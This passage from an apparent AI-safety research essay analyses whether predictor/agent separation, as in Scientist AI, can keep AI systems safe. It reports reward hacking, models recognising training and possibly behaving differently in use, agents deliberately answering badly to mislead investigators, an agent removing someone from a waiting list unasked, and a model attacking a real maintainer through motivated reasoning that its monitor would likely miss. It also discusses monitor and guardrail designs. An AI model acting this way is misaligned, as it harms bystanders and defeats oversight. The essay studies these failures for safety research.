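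Text can also change what a model learns from a reward. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model took shortcuts in more than 99% of cases and then became misaligned in other ways. When one line in its instructions presented the shortcuts as acceptable, the model took them just as often, but the later misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers suspect that pretraining had linked such shortcuts with bad behaviour in general, so rewarding the shortcuts strengthened the rest. If they are right, the effect of a reward depends on what the model has already learned by imitation, so the contributions of imitation and reward can't be measured separately and added up.

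### From imitated text to recorded claims

A chatbot acts by predicting what an AI assistant would say next, so if its training text leads it to expect assistants to hide their values, it will do the same. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" character will behave, and in a chatbot that prediction is also the model's behaviour.

In Scientist AI, a story about a rogue AI would enter the data as a record that someone wrote the story. The predictor could then give a high probability to the statement that a certain chatbot would hide its values, and nothing would carry out the behaviour described. Tice's results are a good reason to avoid plain imitation, but they don't test whether contextualization prevents goals in the text from passing to the predictor. To test that, researchers could train two models of equal size on the same material, one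 as plain text and one as records of who claimed what, and vary the stories about AI in both. The results would count against Claim 1 if the stories caused correlated errors in the second model's estimates of real harms, in a direction that favoured some outcome.

The results show how sensitive a predictor might be to its sources. The good documents made up about 1% of the training text, and adding them only at the end of training worked nearly as well as using them throughout. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the predictor's data with hostile intent, which may be hard to ensure for a dataset drawn from the whole internet, even if every document carries its author's name.

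Scientist AI's training also penalizes answers that contradict each other, and experiments on language models suggest that training for consistency can preserve a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave and trained them with seven methods that reward similar answers to related questions. The training generally reduced reward hacking but increased flattery. These methods build their targets from a model's own answers, whereas Scientist AI's loss also ties the predictor to the data. The results are therefore a reason to check which errors survive Scientist AI's training, but they don't show that it would amplify them.

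### Recognizing training from the inside

Any test of claim 1 assumes that a predictor behaves in use as it did when tested. In a LawZero experiment relevant to this assumption, language models identified the sentence during which researchers had disturbed their activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers). *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to eight models with up to 36 billion parameters.

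The disturbance was either random noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. When it was strong enough, even the weakest of the eight models picked the disturbed sentence out of two about 80% of the time. To check whether models were choosing that sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered at least 95% of these correctly when the disturbance was moderate.

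When there was only one sentence and no disturbance, no model reported a disturbance more than 13% of the time. Most models reported strong noise in at least 96% of trials. The models had much more trouble naming the kind of disturbance, but two Qwen models got better at it as the dropout or noise grew stronger. They improved when the labels were "dropout" and "noise" or synonyms, but not with any of 50 unrelated pairs of labels.

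The result most relevant to predictors came from Olmo, a model whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. The copy trained only to predict text located the disturbance better than chance, and every later copy was more than 95% accurate. Training to predict text was therefore enough to produce some of this ability, without rewards for answering questions or acting.

Developers who train with dropout switch it off afterwards, so a model that recognized dropout could in principle give the expected answer during training and a different one in use. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model might benefit from this, because training would change a model that gave its own preferred answer. The experiment didn't test whether any model behaves this way, and the models' technical reports don't mention dropout or noise in training.

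The argument also applies only if the model already prefers some answers for reasons other than accuracy. A predictor that only matched the Bayesian posterior would give the same answer whether or not it recognized training. Recognizing training therefore doesn't create a preference that would contradict claim 1, but it could hide an existing one from developers who compare the predictor's answers with known facts during training. Training without dropout, as developers do for many recent language models, would remove this particular signal but not differences in the questions themselves. Fornasiere and colleagues also cite a June 2026 report in which Anthropic says its recent models can distinguish training from deployment.

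## What is found inside trained networks

These designs separate the world model from the decision policy, but a trained network may not keep them separate. Training can put knowledge of the world into a network that developers meant only to act, and it might put a planner into one that they meant only to predict. Mathematical proofs partly settle the first case by showing that a capable agent must contain a world model. Whether predictors come to contain planners is an empirical question, and the best evidence so far comes from small networks that play games.

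### Capable agents must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach many different multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of its environment. An investigator can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices alone.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent has at least two possible actions, sees the whole state and never randomizes. A goal is a list of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list. The proof also assumes that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance.

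Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action leads from one given state to another, and let *p̂* be the investigator's estimate. Then

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The investigator obtains the estimate by setting either-or goals. Suppose a warehouse robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot may switch on a green light and then push the door 100 times with at most *k* openings, or switch on a red light and then push it 100 times with more than *k* openings. A competent robot picks the more likely option. At *k* = 29 it should choose red, because the chance of more than 29 openings is 54%. At *k* = 30 it should choose green, because the chance of at most 30 openings is 55%. The investigator can infer from this change that the door opens about 30% of the time. The investigator only needs to see which light the robot chooses, so the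 robot never has to touch the door.

A robot that achieved only half the best possible success rate would reveal nearly as much, because it would still have to switch somewhere between *k* = 28 and *k* = 32.

The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. With *δ* = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error for the sticky door is at most 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. A very capable agent may therefore not represent a disaster that one of its actions causes one time in a thousand.

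Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. But each agent already had an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment showed that the procedure can recover a known model from an agent's choices, but didn't test whether an agent built without a model had acquired one.

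*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that randomize and to environments they observe only partly. Randomizing makes the investigator's estimate less accurate, but the agent must still learn how its environment works.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required competence only on average and showed that it forces an agent to represent only the distinctions that its tasks test. Suppose an agent can see only part of its environment and has to bet on whether a door will open. It should bet "yes" whether the chance is 60% or 90%, so an observer can't tell from its bets which figure it has learned. The observer can infer the figure if the agent has to choose between a bet on the door and lotteries with various known odds. Nayebi's result about "informational modularity" guarantees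 only that the agent's memory keeps the distinctions that each group of tasks needs, so the network may still store them all in the same place.

An agent with a very short horizon doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent concerned only with the next step can't be used to bound the transition probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is best. This is mildly encouraging for restricted decision policies, since a one-step policy can be simple and contain no world model, although in the divided designs it is supposed to have a strong separate one to draw on.

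### A world model need not contain an agent

The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because a world model leaves the goal open, as a road map leaves the destination open, and so doesn't determine any choice. Richens and colleagues explain their result as one side of a triangle connecting world models, goals and policies. A planner uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what an agent wants, uses a policy and a world model to find the goal. Their own procedure uses a policy and its goals to find the world model. The complete world model of the 20-state environment is a table of 2,000 probabilities, which doesn't specify which action to take.

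This supports the separation assumption, but only by showing that a world model can exist without an agent. Training could still produce a model that does its own planning, because planning may help it predict people. As Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is also enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further experience. That is a reason to worry that the separation won't last in use (claim 4), even if claim 1 is true.

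Richens and colleagues also see a use for their theorem in safety. Designs such as Guaranteed Safe AI need an accurate world model, and developers might extract one from an agent that already performs well. But the procedure assumes that the agent chooses competently when the investigator questions it. An agent that deliberately chose badly on some questions would give the investigator a false model, and the errors might be in the parts of the model that a safety proof relies on.

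### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network takes in a position and, after one pass through 15 layers, outputs a probability for every legal move. It has no built-in procedure for considering later moves.

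The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move while it is still choosing the knight's.

To check this, they used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. A large change in the output means the square's activations held important information. When they patched the square where the third move would land (the rook's move in the example), the log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other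 square had an average effect of 0.55.

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. This connection is a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, and setting it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. A probe on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

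Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly by position.

This result is especially relevant to claim 1, that training for prediction creates no preference about outcomes, because the network's developers trained it to predict which moves a search by an earlier version would favour. By learning to predict a planner, the network acquired some ability to plan, presumably because this made its predictions more accurate. A large model that learns to predict people could acquire the same ability. A predictor can therefore already contain much of the machinery that an agent would need. This isn't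 yet a preference about outcomes, since the network's predicted moves lead towards checkmate only when someone plays them.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone and had no separate component for predicting what its moves would do.

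Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board. Together, the predictions form routes across the board. These routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent often replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes matched its later behaviour more closely, as one would expect if it had used the time to plan.

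A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the agent's plans and watched what it did. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the activation patterns that the probes associated with the long route. The agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

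*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network builds its plans. Certain groups of activations, called path channels, store the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square. The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time. For example, the weights for "right" shift activity one square to the right, just as a push to the right moves a box. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that the network can switch to another route.

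The same weights therefore carry out the search and hold part of the network's knowledge of how moves change the board. Developers couldn't freeze this world model and restrict only the planner, because changing the weights would affect both.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that the path channels matter by erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the remaining channels cut it by 10.5%. They also made the plan-extending weights 1.4 times as large, and the network could then solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This is a small reason for caution about claim 2, that limits on action choice bound the whole system, because a network's planning range in training may not show how far it can plan after a minor change.

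Both Sokoban networks learned to act, so they don't show what happens in a network that learns only to predict. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but left open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments. Developers can also keep the parts apart by training them separately, as Meta's researchers did when they froze V-JEPA 2's encoder before adding a predictor and a planner.

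### World models that learn only what affects the score

The world model and planner of MuZero, a game-playing system, appear as separate parts in its diagram, but training links them closely. The learned model predicts only what the search needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that only three quantities enter the training loss: the reward, the value (expected future reward) and the policy (the probability of each move). The predicted state has no target of its own, so it doesn't have to resemble the real board.

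The general idea is value equivalence. For a policy *π* and a function *V* that assigns a value to every state, a world model *m* gives the current state *s* the value

*T*(*s*) = E[*r* + *γV*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state that *m* predicts when *π* chooses the action, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value-equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same *T*(*s*) in every state for all of them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training in this way.

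Value-equivalent models can predict different outcomes. Suppose opening a valve fills a reservoir half the time and floods a cellar the other half, and the designers assign both outcomes a value of 5. A model that always predicts a full reservoir gets the value right. If the designers later correct the value of a flood to −100, the true expected value becomes −47.5, but the model still predicts 5.

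This kind of model saves effort because it ignores whatever doesn't affect the score. But what it learns depends on the goal and on the policies that generated its training data. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), Jinke He found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies it hadn't encountered in training, which limited how much further planning could improve the system's play. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its learned policy guides the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

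Developers therefore can't expect the world model from such a system to work well with a more cautious planner. The new planner would consider different actions, and the model would be least reliable for those actions. A guardrail would have a similar problem if it relied on the model to predict harms that never affected the score. Scientist AI and V-JEPA 2 avoid this particular danger because their world models learn from data about the world, not from rewards.

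### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Learning from data doesn't guarantee a general model of the world. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, introduces a test called an inductive bias probe. Researchers give a trained model a small amount of data from a new task and examine how it extrapolates. If the model has learned the law behind its original data, its extrapolations should follow that law.

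Vafa and colleagues tested a model that predicted planetary orbits accurately. When they adapted it to tasks that depend on the force behind the orbits, it didn't apply Newton's law. It is possible to predict a planet's position well without knowing about that force. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with gravity.

Models of the board game Othello used a different shortcut, tending to extrapolate from the legal moves rather than the full position. Two positions can allow the same moves and still differ in who is winning. The shortcuts had practical drawbacks, since models that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better after fine-tuning for new tasks that rely on the underlying world model.

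These results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies only to agents that already succeed at many kinds of goals. They fit well with Nayebi's point that a system has to represent only what its tasks test. Next-step prediction requires a system to represent a great deal, but apparently not always the law that produced the data.

In the divided designs, low prediction error could give developers too much confidence in a guardrail. Harmful plans may be unlike anything in the training data, and a model that has learned the usual pattern without the law behind it could misjudge them. Scientist AI is explicitly trained to infer the hidden causes behind the data, which might help, but Vafa and colleagues didn't test a predictor of that kind.

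### How much probing can establish

The evidence for planning in Leela and the Sokoban networks is strong because the probes beat sensible baselines and the interventions changed the output in the expected way. A probe alone would be much weaker evidence because, as Richens and colleagues note, it can be unclear whether a world model is in the network, in the probe or partly in both. Their own method, however, may miss knowledge in an agent that plans badly.

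Even convincing evidence of a planner inside a network doesn't establish what the network will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, returned to Leela and worked out which move it would output if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output didn't. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, where a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. But the solutions usually required a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer-looking moves. When the researchers changed the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

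Leela's network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. The two outputs share the same 15 layers, so a network's knowledge and its choice can conflict even when they aren't in separate parts. The result is also an example of knowledge that a system's answer doesn't reflect, which was one of the objections to Scientist AI.

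Finding a planner inside a predictor would not by itself refute claim 1, since the planner might only help make forecasts. Researchers would also have to identify the planner's goal and show that the planner selected answers for their effects on the world, even when this made the answers less accurate.

Failing to find a planner proves much less than finding one. Jenner's team knew the best line of play in every puzzle, so they knew which future moves to look for. Bush's team guessed correctly that the Sokoban agent would plan square by square. A general predictor has no board, and it might plan only in response to rare questions or store its plans in a form that a simple probe can't read. Even though the Sokoban network was small, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and still couldn't interpret 21 of them. An unsuccessful search would be more reassuring if the same researchers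 had already found planners that colleagues deliberately hid in similar networks.

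## Deployed systems that merge or separate prediction and action

Deployed systems also test the separation assumption. This test is cruder than inspecting networks but closer to what developers build. Language-model agents fully merge prediction and action. Pretraining on text and later reinforcement learning shape the same weights, and although a scaffold passes on the network's commands, a single network both predicts what an action will do and chooses the action. Controllers in data centres and oil refineries keep prediction and action separate, and some have done so for decades.

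### Calibration after training for action

Merging prediction and action can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The best-known figures are from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of a multiple-choice exam, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points for the base model (an ECE of 0.007) and 7.4 points after further training (0.074).

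Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with open-ended questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They had models answer each question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so a model that gave some version of "Paris" in seven answers out of ten counted as 70% confident. Across four families of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, and models with instruction training were not.

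Their explanation is that pretraining removes errors that are easy to correct. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, a simple adjustment would lower its loss, and training would probably have found it. This explanation applies only if the network can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Base models that reasoned step by step also lost their calibration, presumably because the answer depended on reasoning they had not yet generated. Training for action is therefore not the only cause. Scientist AI's Explainer also reasons before it answers, so its developers would have to check it for the same fault.

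Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers distorts a network's probabilities. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time on some kind of question and answer B 30%. A network that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has the lowest log loss, but it is correct in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, while a network that always gives A is correct in 70%. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though A is right only 70% of the time.

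Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, proved a related result and measured the effect on a model with 8 billion parameters. As the model trained on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence (expected calibration error counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy) rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, so these increases reflect only what the last stage added. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised training on examples did, but left models overconfident. The supervised models were much better calibrated, even on unfamiliar data.

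Common scoring methods make overconfidence worse. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the reward models used in training often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. The same paper cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, which is a problem for a system that has to check its own plans.

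Some of the damage can be repaired by a kind of separation. Ma and colleagues made the model state its confidence after each answer. They rewarded the answer for being correct and the stated confidence for matching the model's actual success, and applied each reward only to its own part of the text. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy was as good as under ordinary reinforcement learning. Earlier methods that combined both aims in one reward had reduced accuracy.

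An average gap of 13 percentage points is still far too large for a guardrail. If a guardrail blocks actions with an estimated chance of harm of at least 5%, it will pass an action for which the model estimates a 2% chance, even if such actions cause harm 10% of the time.

### An agent that could identify the harm and attacked anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a worse gap between prediction and choice. In July 2026 it was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with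 the test, after describing them as part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

An obvious explanation is that the model was mistaken about who was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 clarifications into that summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model resume its task in a simulation with no internet connection or asked it directly about the situation.

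With about four clarifications, the model said more than half the time that an attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise, but the attack rate did not change. With all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs.

Prohibiting attacks worked much better than giving the model information about harm. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from every run. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%, so the ban greatly reduced attacks but did not reliably prevent them.

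Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them, including Mythos 5.

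None of this proves that the model considered the harm while it was acting. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems, and a direct question may lead a network to work out something that it never works out during a task. This matters less for the separation assumption, because either way the network could produce the right prediction, and the prediction did not determine what it did. Leela's two outputs disagreed in a similar way when the network rated one move higher and played another.

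The task also seems to have distorted the predictions. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than any other model tested. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it was deployed in June 2026. Every invalid reason the researchers found in any model favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also concluded more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, without evidence for the change.

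Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task, but they didn't know enough about the training to confirm it. The errors consistently favoured one outcome, but they appeared in a network trained to act, so if anything they are a reason to keep the predictor separate. The same pattern in a pure predictor would count against claim 1, that training for prediction creates no preference about outcomes.

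The behaviour also occurred in tests on 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 carried an attack on an outsider to its last stage in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while six other models did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's later models did far better, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the statement that its tool results were fabricated.

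The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. *AI Safety* recounts how an Australian asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the list, which he had not asked it to do, and could not undo the change. Any competent predictor could have determined whether someone would lose a place, but the system did not require that prediction before the agent acted.

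### Data-centre cooling

Google at first kept prediction separate from control in its data centres, then gradually gave the predictor control. In 2014 a Google engineer, Jim Gao, trained a neural network to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the energy the building uses to the energy its computers use. The typical error was 0.004 on a value of about 1.1. By 2016 Google and its sister company DeepMind were using such networks to recommend cooling settings, and they reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. In 2018 they announced that the system was setting the controls itself.

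Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and an optimizer looked for the combination that used the least energy within safety constraints the operators had written. The system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. It sent the remaining instructions to the building's own control system, which checked them against a second set of limits before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control to ordinary rule-based control at any time.

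DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30%, up from 12% when the system started some months earlier. It had kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. The announcement included no figures for rejected instructions or near misses, so the energy results are much better documented than the safety results. In 2022 DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13% from trials of a related system at two commercial sites.

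### Refineries and chemical plants

Model predictive control, the method LeCun compares his planner to, has kept the model separate from decision-making since the 1970s. A 2003 survey by the engineers Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell counted more than 4,500 industrial applications, most of them in oil refining. Engineers move a plant's valves in planned tests, record the effects and fit a model to them, usually a simple linear one. An optimizer uses the model to choose settings several steps ahead and passes them as targets to basic controllers that hold each flow or temperature steady. The optimizer can't exceed the limits on the settings. It can usually exceed limits on the resulting temperatures and pressures, at a penalty much like LeCun's guardrail costs, when it finds no better option.

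The final safeguard in such a plant is a separate shutdown system that doesn't use the model. It has its own sensors and stops the process when, for example, a pressure gets too high, regardless of what the optimizer predicted. Under safety standards, this system should be independent of the ordinary controls. A guardrail lacks that independence if it gets its harm estimates from the planner's own world model.

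| System | What predicts | What chooses | What can block an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | One network | The same network | Permissions and monitors, where developers add them |
| Google cooling, 2016 | Neural networks | Software recommends, a person decides | The person |
| Google cooling, 2018 | Neural networks | An optimizer with written constraints | Local controls and operators |
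| Refinery control | A model fitted to plant tests | An optimizer | Basic controls and a separate shutdown system |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail (proposed) | A predictor | An untrusted agent | A threshold on the predictor's harm estimate |

Separating prediction from action is easier here because the domains are narrow. A thermometer can measure the most important harm, engineers can set a numerical limit on it, and a safe fallback already exists. Mistakes in the model usually show up within minutes or hours, and a chiller doesn't change its behaviour in response to predictions about it. An agent that answers e-mail or writes software has almost none of these features. The original Safeguarded AI programme looked for applications with some of them.

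The models are also weak in ways that matter for the separation assumption. A linear model of a distillation column contains no information about people and is too simple to contain a hidden planner. Decades of safe use are good evidence that limits on action choice can work when the world model covers one plant, but very little evidence that they can work when it covers everything.

### The pressure to let predictors act

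The history of products is most useful for judging claim 4, that the separation lasts in use. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that it won't last, for two reasons. The first is economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As the program improves, the person becomes the main source of delay and eventually of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves. Later the programs chose, and from around 2007 teams increasingly lost through human errors, including slips with the mouse. In another of the essay's examples, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning.

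Google's cooling system fits this argument. Operators had learned from its recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so Google had the system carry them out itself. There is pressure from the start to loosen any limit that reduces energy savings, and DeepMind planned to widen the system's operating range as the technology matured.

But the change removed only the human approval. The predictions, written constraints and local checks stayed separate, because automatic checks cost little compared with an overheated server hall. Refineries have kept their shutdown systems for the same reason, and because of regulation. Gwern allows that law and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. The record so far suggests a narrower version of claim 4, in which people give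 up slow and expensive separations fairly quickly but can keep inexpensive ones for decades, at least where the operator pays for accidents.

Gwern's second reason is that agents will be better even at prediction. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think. It can also refrain from acting, so in principle it can do whatever a tool can do. But this holds only if the agent learns when acting doesn't help, and the calibration results suggest that training one network to act can make its probabilities worse while its answers get better. That tradeoff is usually good for a user who wants the job done, but bad for a guardrail.

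Choosing data does give an advantage, but a scaffold or a person can provide part of it by choosing experiments between training runs, which Scientist AI's rules allow.

Language models are the largest example in Gwern's favour. They began as text predictors, and developers turned them into agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says developers did this because it made business sense and users wanted it. It also argues that AIs trained to be more effective will tend to behave more like agents, even if their engineers would prefer docile tools.

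### Bengio's answer

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio doesn't dispute the demand for agents but argues that judging whether a proposed action would hurt people takes only prediction, so the judge needn't be an agent. AI companies already put monitors around their models. Weak monitors will eventually fail against strong agents, and strong agents used as monitors might themselves deceive, so Bengio proposes using a strong predictor with no goals. This monitor wouldn't have to compete with agents, because companies would buy it to use alongside them.

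An automatic check avoids much of the economic argument, but not all of it, because unlike a person, it can speed up along with the agent. In experiments by Zhao's team, guardrails that could block actions made agents process several times as much text, and some agents completed less of their work. Both effects would reduce profit for a company that charges by the task.

*AI Safety* proposes making the predictor part of a larger system. An agent might propose a software patch, for example, and the predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. Ordinary software outside the agent would control the agent's permissions. A silent monitor would receive copies of the agent's actions over a one-way channel, without querying the agent or changing its inputs, and would report separately to a person or an outside control system.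 This is meant to keep a capable agent from noticing the monitor and changing its behaviour. The design is closer to a refinery's layers than to current agents, and an important advantage is that some layers don't depend on the predictor being right. The paper reports no trial of the design.

In April 2026 Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the same predictor could also become the core of an agent. A program would query it for the probability that each possible action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, then derive a policy from these probabilities. Bengio expects that a modified form of training would give this agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor.

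No published theorem covers that agent yet, and the step brings back problems that the pure predictor was meant to avoid. A policy that picks the action with the highest predicted chance of success is a planner, so it can choose actions that score well only because the model is wrong. The agent's goals would at least be written down where people can inspect them, whereas no one can provide this for the goals of Mythos 5. But a customer who finds the safety goal inconvenient could leave it out, and the safety argument of Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover that misuse. Bengio told Wiblin that extreme concentration of power was probably a more likely danger than loss of control, partly because a technical path to avoiding loss of control now seemed visible.

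Wiblin reasonably objected that if this approach would produce more capable systems, as Bengio believes, the leading companies should already be investing in it. Bengio answered that they don't really understand the idea, whose mathematics was still unpublished, and that competition keeps them making small changes to their current methods. His point about competition concedes a lot to Gwern. A predictor at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has, and it might arrive after agents have become standard.

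No general-purpose system of the proposed kind has a public record of deployment, so nobody yet knows how a separate predictor would fare with impatient customers. Comparing existing products can't answer this, because a refinery controller and a language-model agent differ in nearly every way, not only in whether they separate prediction from action. The monitors that companies run today are the closest available test, and they give some support to Bengio's worry about them. After an earlier incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.
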